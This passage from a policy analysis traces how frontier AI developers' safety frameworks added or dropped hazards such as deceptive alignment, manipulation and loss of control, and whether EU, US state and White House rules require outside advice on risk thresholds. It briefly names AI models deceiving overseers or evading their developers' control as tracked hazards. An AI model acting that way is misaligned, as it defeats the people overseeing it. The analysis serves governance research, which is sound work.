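Google DeepMind removed several numbers from its thresholds. In version 1.0, one threshold for AI research was a model that could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 gave the example of AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 rate. Since version 3.0, the threshold has been progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Version 3.0 also changed the threshold for help with cyberattacks from a tenfold reduction in cost to additional expected harm "at severe scale".

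The new definitions, which Flynn and colleagues describe as sharper, are closer to a true risk threshold than the old capability levels were. But they give no figure for "severe", so an outsider can't tell whether the company has raised or lowered its threshold, and in that respect the older wording was better.

The biological threshold narrowed in version 2.0 and later widened. Version 1.0 had one level for helping non-experts with known threats and another for helping experts develop new ones. Version 2.0 replaced these with a single level for helping people with few resources cause mass casualties, which removed the trigger for expert attackers. Version 3.0 extended the level to people with moderate resources, and version 3.1 added the lower tier for less severe attacks. In May 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both had a separate level for more expert attackers.

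*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary written in a personal capacity by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, praises the lower tier as an improvement because it makes the company act before a risk becomes severe. The commentary also complains that Google DeepMind never explains how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. It criticises the company for saying that outsiders may take part "as needed" without specifying when, in what role or with what information. Unless the company defines the line between the two levels, people outside it cannot tell whether anyone's advice changed where that line sits.

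### Opposite decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, from December 2023, but dropped the category in April 2025 because persuasion didn't meet its new criteria for tracking a risk. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, which overlaps substantially with persuasion. Both companies say they consult outside experts and governments, so consultation alone can't explain their opposite decisions. They may have consulted different people, or weighed the same advice differently.

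The criteria themselves probably had more effect. OpenAI said Meta's framework partly informed them, and the two sets are very similar. Both require a harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, which is hard to show for persuasion because people usually change their minds gradually and can change them back. Google DeepMind accepts that manipulation harms people more slowly, but treats this as a reason for lighter security around the model, not for leaving the hazard off the list. Meta's public document may therefore have helped remove a hazard from OpenAI's list, a kind of outside influence the Seoul drafters don't seem to have had in mind.

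The companies also disagree about nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked them together with chemical and biological ones. In 2025 OpenAI moved them to its Research Categories, the tier without High or Critical thresholds, two months after Google DeepMind added them to its main list. Meta put them in its emerging group a year later. As a result, neither OpenAI nor Meta has a threshold for these weapons that a government could advise on.

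Anthropic's changes have given outsiders a greater role in checking its assessments, but not in choosing hazards. Its version 2.2 limited the yearly external review to whether the company followed its procedures. After the February 2026 rewrite, according to the commentary on Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Anthropic committed to publishing Risk Reports on its models and to seeking external review of them under certain conditions. A reviewer who sees the company's whole argument about risk could point out a missing hazard, but would still be assessing models against a list that Anthropic had already drawn up.

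### What else could explain the changes

Two recorded consultations came early enough to have influenced some of these decisions. The UK AI Security Institute invited signatories to present draft frameworks at the San Francisco conference in November 2024. Google DeepMind and Meta both had speakers at the OECD session on 7 February 2025, days after publishing new versions of their frameworks.

| Change | Company's explanation | Earlier consultation on record | Effect |
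|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, February 2025 | Planned since May 2024; experts in general | San Francisco conference | Hazards added |
| Google DeepMind adds deceptive alignment, February 2025 | Planned since May 2024; experts in general | San Francisco conference | Hazard added |
| Google DeepMind drops autonomy, February 2025 | None in the main text | San Francisco conference | Hazard removed |
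| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | Does not meet criteria partly based on Meta's | "External consultations", undated | Hazard removed |
| OpenAI moves nuclear and radiological weapons to its research tier, April 2025 | Do not yet meet its criteria | "External consultations", undated | Hazards removed from the main list |
| Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, September 2025 | Its own research | OECD session | Hazard added |
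| Google DeepMind adds a lower CBRN level, April 2026 | To spot less extreme risks sooner | OECD session | Threshold calibrated |
| Meta adds loss of control, April 2026 | Internal research; more advanced models | OECD session | Hazard added |
| Meta adopts "substantially contribute", April 2026 | None | OECD session | Threshold calibrated |

The timing is weak evidence that outside advice changed the lists. The published documents don't show what anyone advised in San Francisco. The OECD session is slightly more likely to have had an influence, because participants advised considering a broad range of harms, and Google DeepMind and Meta later added hazards to their lists. But Google DeepMind added manipulation seven months after the session, and Meta added loss of control fourteen months after it, so other developments in AI could explain the changes. Neither company mentions the session.

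Google DeepMind's own research is a convincing explanation for the additions of February 2025, which the company had planned in writing. It is also a reasonable explanation for the manipulation category, which the company links to specific work. Meta's claim about its loss-of-control outcomes is harder to assess because the company doesn't identify the internal research behind them.

Meta's decision to add loss of control seems better explained by what it expected of future models than by anything it had observed in Muse Spark. Meta announced version 2 together with its safety findings on Muse Spark, which it considered much more capable than its predecessors, so it had tested for loss of control before it published the category. It found that the model lacked the autonomy needed to pose the risk. Safety frameworks should work this way, because listing a hazard only after a model poses it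 is too late.

Companies probably also imitated their competitors. Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment one day after Meta published version 1.1, which had nothing comparable. Meta, which says it follows developments through "engagement with peer companies", later caught up by adding loss of control. It used a different design, starting from the safeguards that could fail, while Google DeepMind defines its levels by a model's reasoning ability. Imitation doesn't explain harmful manipulation well, because Google DeepMind added it just after OpenAI had abandoned persuasion.

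The Seoul ministerial statement had also named the hazard, nearly two years before Meta began tracking it. Meta still left it out of version 1.1, published nine months after the statement. If the statement influenced Meta at all, it did so slowly or through another party.

Legal requirements are a serious alternative explanation for adding both harmful manipulation and loss of control, because OpenAI included both in the list it wrote for Californian and European regulators. Some of Google DeepMind's wording also suggests legal influence. In version 1.0 the company would involve outsiders "where appropriate", but version 3.0 changed this to "where required or appropriate". Version 3.0 also refers to managing "systemic risk", the term used in the EU's AI Act. Version 3.1 cites Anthropic's framework for complying with California's law among the documents that informed it.

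Google DeepMind has kept a single framework, while OpenAI and Anthropic have published separate documents for regulators. The commentary on version 3.1 is tentatively positive about the single framework. One document is easier to follow, but readers can't tell which hazards Google DeepMind would track if no law required it, whereas they can compare OpenAI's two lists.

The company's research and the law are enough to explain the addition of manipulation without any outside adviser. The research could have supplied the content, and the approaching legal duties could have determined the date. By 2026, competitors, regulation and the prospect of more autonomous models all gave Meta reason to add loss of control, but the published texts do not show which mattered most.

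### What a comparison of versions cannot prove

Published versions don't show the drafts between them. An adviser might have persuaded Meta to add a third loss-of-control outcome to a draft in January 2026, and a manager might have removed it in March, without anyone outside the company knowing.

Comparing versions also misses advice to leave the list unchanged. If officials told Meta that nuclear weapons didn't yet need a threshold, that advice may have mattered as much as any addition, but the list would look the same as if Meta had decided without them.

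Crediting a change to internal research doesn't rule out outside influence either. Meta says its threat modelling draws on outside experts and "engagements with governments", so an outsider's idea could come up in a workshop and appear months later as an internal finding. But Meta described this outside input in almost the same words in 2025, when its list left out loss of control, and in 2026, when the list included it, so the description can't explain why the list changed.

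Meta could provide much better evidence without revealing anything dangerous by publishing the dates of its workshops, the outcomes that outside participants proposed, and which of the four criteria each rejected proposal failed. The rejected proposals would be especially informative because they would show whether outsiders had warned Meta about a hazard before it was ready to track it.

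## Whether later laws and pledges require outside input

No rule requires Meta or any other signatory to publish such a record. The EU, three American states and the White House have issued rules or pledges since the Seoul commitment on how companies manage severe AI risks, but none requires a company to take outside advice on where to set a threshold. They mostly involve outsiders later, to test models or to check that a company has followed its own rules.

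The European text is the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to comply with their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are statutes. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so most of them probably don't apply to a small signatory such as Magic. California's law already applies, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois duties on frameworks and audits start a year later.

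| Text | Must the company publish its thresholds? | Must it consult outsiders on them? | Must it disclose outside input? | Who chooses the hazards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Yes, except for sensitive details | It "should" | Yes, but it may answer that there was none | The company |
| EU Code | In summary, where this helps to assess or reduce risk | No | Yes, on decisions to proceed with a model | The Code fixes four; the company identifies any others |
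| California SB 53 | It must publish its approach to defining them | No | Only how far evaluators were involved | The law defines three groups |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but "in detail" | No | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | No | As in California, plus an audit report | As in California |
| White House accord | No such pledge reported | No such pledge reported | No such pledge reported | The company; the accord gives examples |

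### The EU Code

The Code uses the term "systemic risk tiers" for thresholds. Under Measure 4.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must define measurable tiers for each risk it has identified. It must base them on what the model can do, though it may add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The company must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it must include a safety margin in case, for example, its tests underestimate the model's capabilities.

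The Code is stricter about thresholds than paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, which lets a company define them in almost any way. To follow the Code, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia would have to add capability thresholds for the four hazards it names.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must fix their criteria in advance so that they can't adjust them when a release is due. This protects against moving a threshold after a model has crossed it, but not against a threshold that was too lenient from the start, which outside advice could prevent.

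Measure 1.1 comes closest to the Seoul clause. A company's framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from external actors, including governments, influences its decisions to develop, release or use a model. Under Measure 7.2, the company must also report whether such input informed its decision about each model. Both provisions concern the decision to proceed, not the choice of tiers. If a government laboratory had helped write a company's biological tier but had no say in any release, the company could arguably answer that outsiders had no influence. The word "whether" also lets a company answer no, as "if at all" does in the Seoul text.

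The AI Office, the Commission body that receives these frameworks, could find out more by requesting companies' records. Companies that follow the Code keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments and provide it on request, and the choice of a tier is surely such a decision. The public would learn less, because the AI Office gets the unredacted framework within five business days, while the company publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office is the authority best placed to learn who advised a company, but it is a foreign regulator for every signatory except Mistral.

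The Code gives outsiders more influence over which risks a company identifies than over its thresholds, whereas the Seoul clause does the reverse. When a company lists the risks its model might pose, Measure 2.1 requires it to consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts and any other initiative the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. If the panel warned of a new risk, the company could still conclude that the risk did not qualify. Wider consultation is optional. The Code mentions expert panels and community consultations only as examples of how a company might gather information about a risk it has already identified.

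### The three state laws

In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency", which explains much of what it left out. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds". Read strictly, this only requires the developer to describe a method, so a company might argue that it needn't publish every threshold, though it would be hard to describe the method properly without them. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is slightly firmer, since it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the same subject.

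All three laws also require the framework to describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. The provision doesn't mention advice on thresholds. When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, which could be zero. A developer that consulted nobody about its thresholds and didn't mention the subject would comply.

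The laws do make it riskier to lie about consultation. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A state attorney general could sue a company for claiming that government biologists had approved its threshold when they had never seen it, but a statement such as "we may consult experts where appropriate" would not expose the company to that risk.

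The rules on secrecy are also stricter than Seoul's. A company that redacts part of its published framework must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full version for five years. Under paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments, a company could leave the information out without telling anyone. But the redaction rule does not cover advisers' names that the company never wrote in the framework.

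Each law also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. The governments that met in Seoul have not agreed on shared thresholds. If they had, those thresholds could have entered companies' frameworks through this requirement.

New York could most easily go further. Its law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" where they would help safety and transparency. The office could arguably use this power, without new legislation, to make companies name those who advised them on thresholds. It is less clear whether the office could make companies seek advice.

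### Auditors and advisers

Illinois is the only state that requires an outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws have no such requirement. From 2028, large developers must hire a third party every year to check whether they have complied with the Illinois law's rules on frameworks, including the rule that they follow their own.

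Checking whether a company complied with a threshold is a different job from advising it on where to set the threshold. Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards once a model doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. In the company's tests, the model raises that chance by 80%, so the company releases it without the extra safeguards. An auditor would check whether the company ran its tests as promised, recorded the results and followed its framework, and would find that it had. An adviser consulted before the company set the threshold might have said that a 50% rise was already too dangerous.

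Auditors under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have little room to make that argument. Their reports cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, and the quality of its internal controls. They may recommend improvements, but these concern the policies and processes "for ensuring compliance". A lenient threshold that the company published and followed isn't a deviation. Anthropic set a similar limit when it excluded "substantive outcomes" from its voluntary compliance review.

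Within those limits, the audit looks strong. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum penalty for failing to get an audit at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

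An audit could also show whether a company sought outside input. If its framework promised that biosecurity experts would review each change to a threshold, the auditor could ask for the dates and correspondence. These would be much better evidence than a general statement in the framework, even if the advice stayed confidential. But this works only if the company's promise is specific enough to check.

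An organisation that helped to choose a threshold would be poorly placed to audit it, because it would have a stake in defending its choice. SaferAI faced a similar conflict when it graded G42's framework after helping to write it. The Illinois law requires auditors to disclose their staff's conflicts of interest but does not expressly bar former advisers.

More audits may be coming. According to DLA Piper (2026), two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft bill under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. Federal licensing would reduce the freedom that the Seoul commitment left to companies, because the home government of most signatories would decide which auditors to trust. The auditors would have no say over thresholds unless Congress added that to their duties.

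### When the law names the hazards

A legal list of hazards reduces the need for outside experts to persuade each company what to assess. The EU Code requires every company that follows it to assess four hazards: CBRN weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Outside input still shaped this list during drafting. The Code's chairs report that companies, civil society and independent experts commented on several drafts. This single process replaced many private consultations.

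This seems to work, since OpenAI's framework for regulators covers the same four hazards as the Code, including manipulation, which its *Preparedness Framework* leaves out.

The American list is narrower. All three state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (New York's amended text has 50 people, although Levi and colleagues give the figure as 100.) The model must also give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

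The legislators set how severe a harm must be, but the developer still has to decide alone how probable that harm can be before the risk becomes intolerable.

The wording also leaves gaps that an adviser could help fill. It omits manipulation, and it seems to exclude a model that coaches a human hacker through an attack, because the human is supervising. The EU Code, by contrast, covers models that make cyberattacks easier for people. Even for the hazards the law lists, companies still need advice about threat scenarios and trigger levels, such as how much CBRN help to a novice is too much.

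Legislators may also be slow to add hazards to the legal list. The chairs of the EU chapter recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with input from independent experts and emergency updates in exceptional cases. New York's new office will recommend any changes to the law in annual reports from 2028, and an Illinois agency will do the same from 2029. Until a new hazard is added, a company that learns of it must decide whether to track it, and a company that treats the list as complete might not look for others.

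### New Delhi and the White House

The voluntary pledges made in New Delhi in 2026 do not renew the Seoul clause on outside input. TIME reported that they did not overtly refer to earlier coordination on AI risk. One pledge, to gather evidence of how people use AI, might help a company estimate a risk, but such evidence is not advice on how much risk to accept. Press reports on the summit do not suggest that the companies withdrew their Seoul commitments.

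President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The other American signatories of those commitments, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic and Microsoft, were not among the six.

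*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an article on the conservative news site The Western Journal, quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to check the same thing, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The external evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. The quoted passages contain no promise to take advice on thresholds.

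The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of areas to monitor. It also requires that models not hack systems in unintended ways. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not set up a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Those standards could include thresholds, and the outside input would then come mainly from competitors.

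The accord formally leaves the Seoul clause in place but may displace it in practice, because the accord is newer, has the American president's signature and gives companies an easier promise to keep. As a home government, the US could have claimed a say in thresholds, but it signed a text that makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely".

### Disclosure since 2025

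The companies disclose little more about advice on thresholds in their 2026 frameworks than they did in 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta published new versions in April, when California's law already applied, but neither credits a named adviser with any change to its hazards or thresholds. OpenAI does not attribute any threshold to an adviser in its framework for regulators either.

Anthropic has gone furthest by committing to seek outside review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions. Those reviews could help the public judge how well the company assesses its models, which is also the focus of the new laws' provisions on third parties. Neither Anthropic's commitment nor the laws require a company to disclose who helped it set its risk thresholds.
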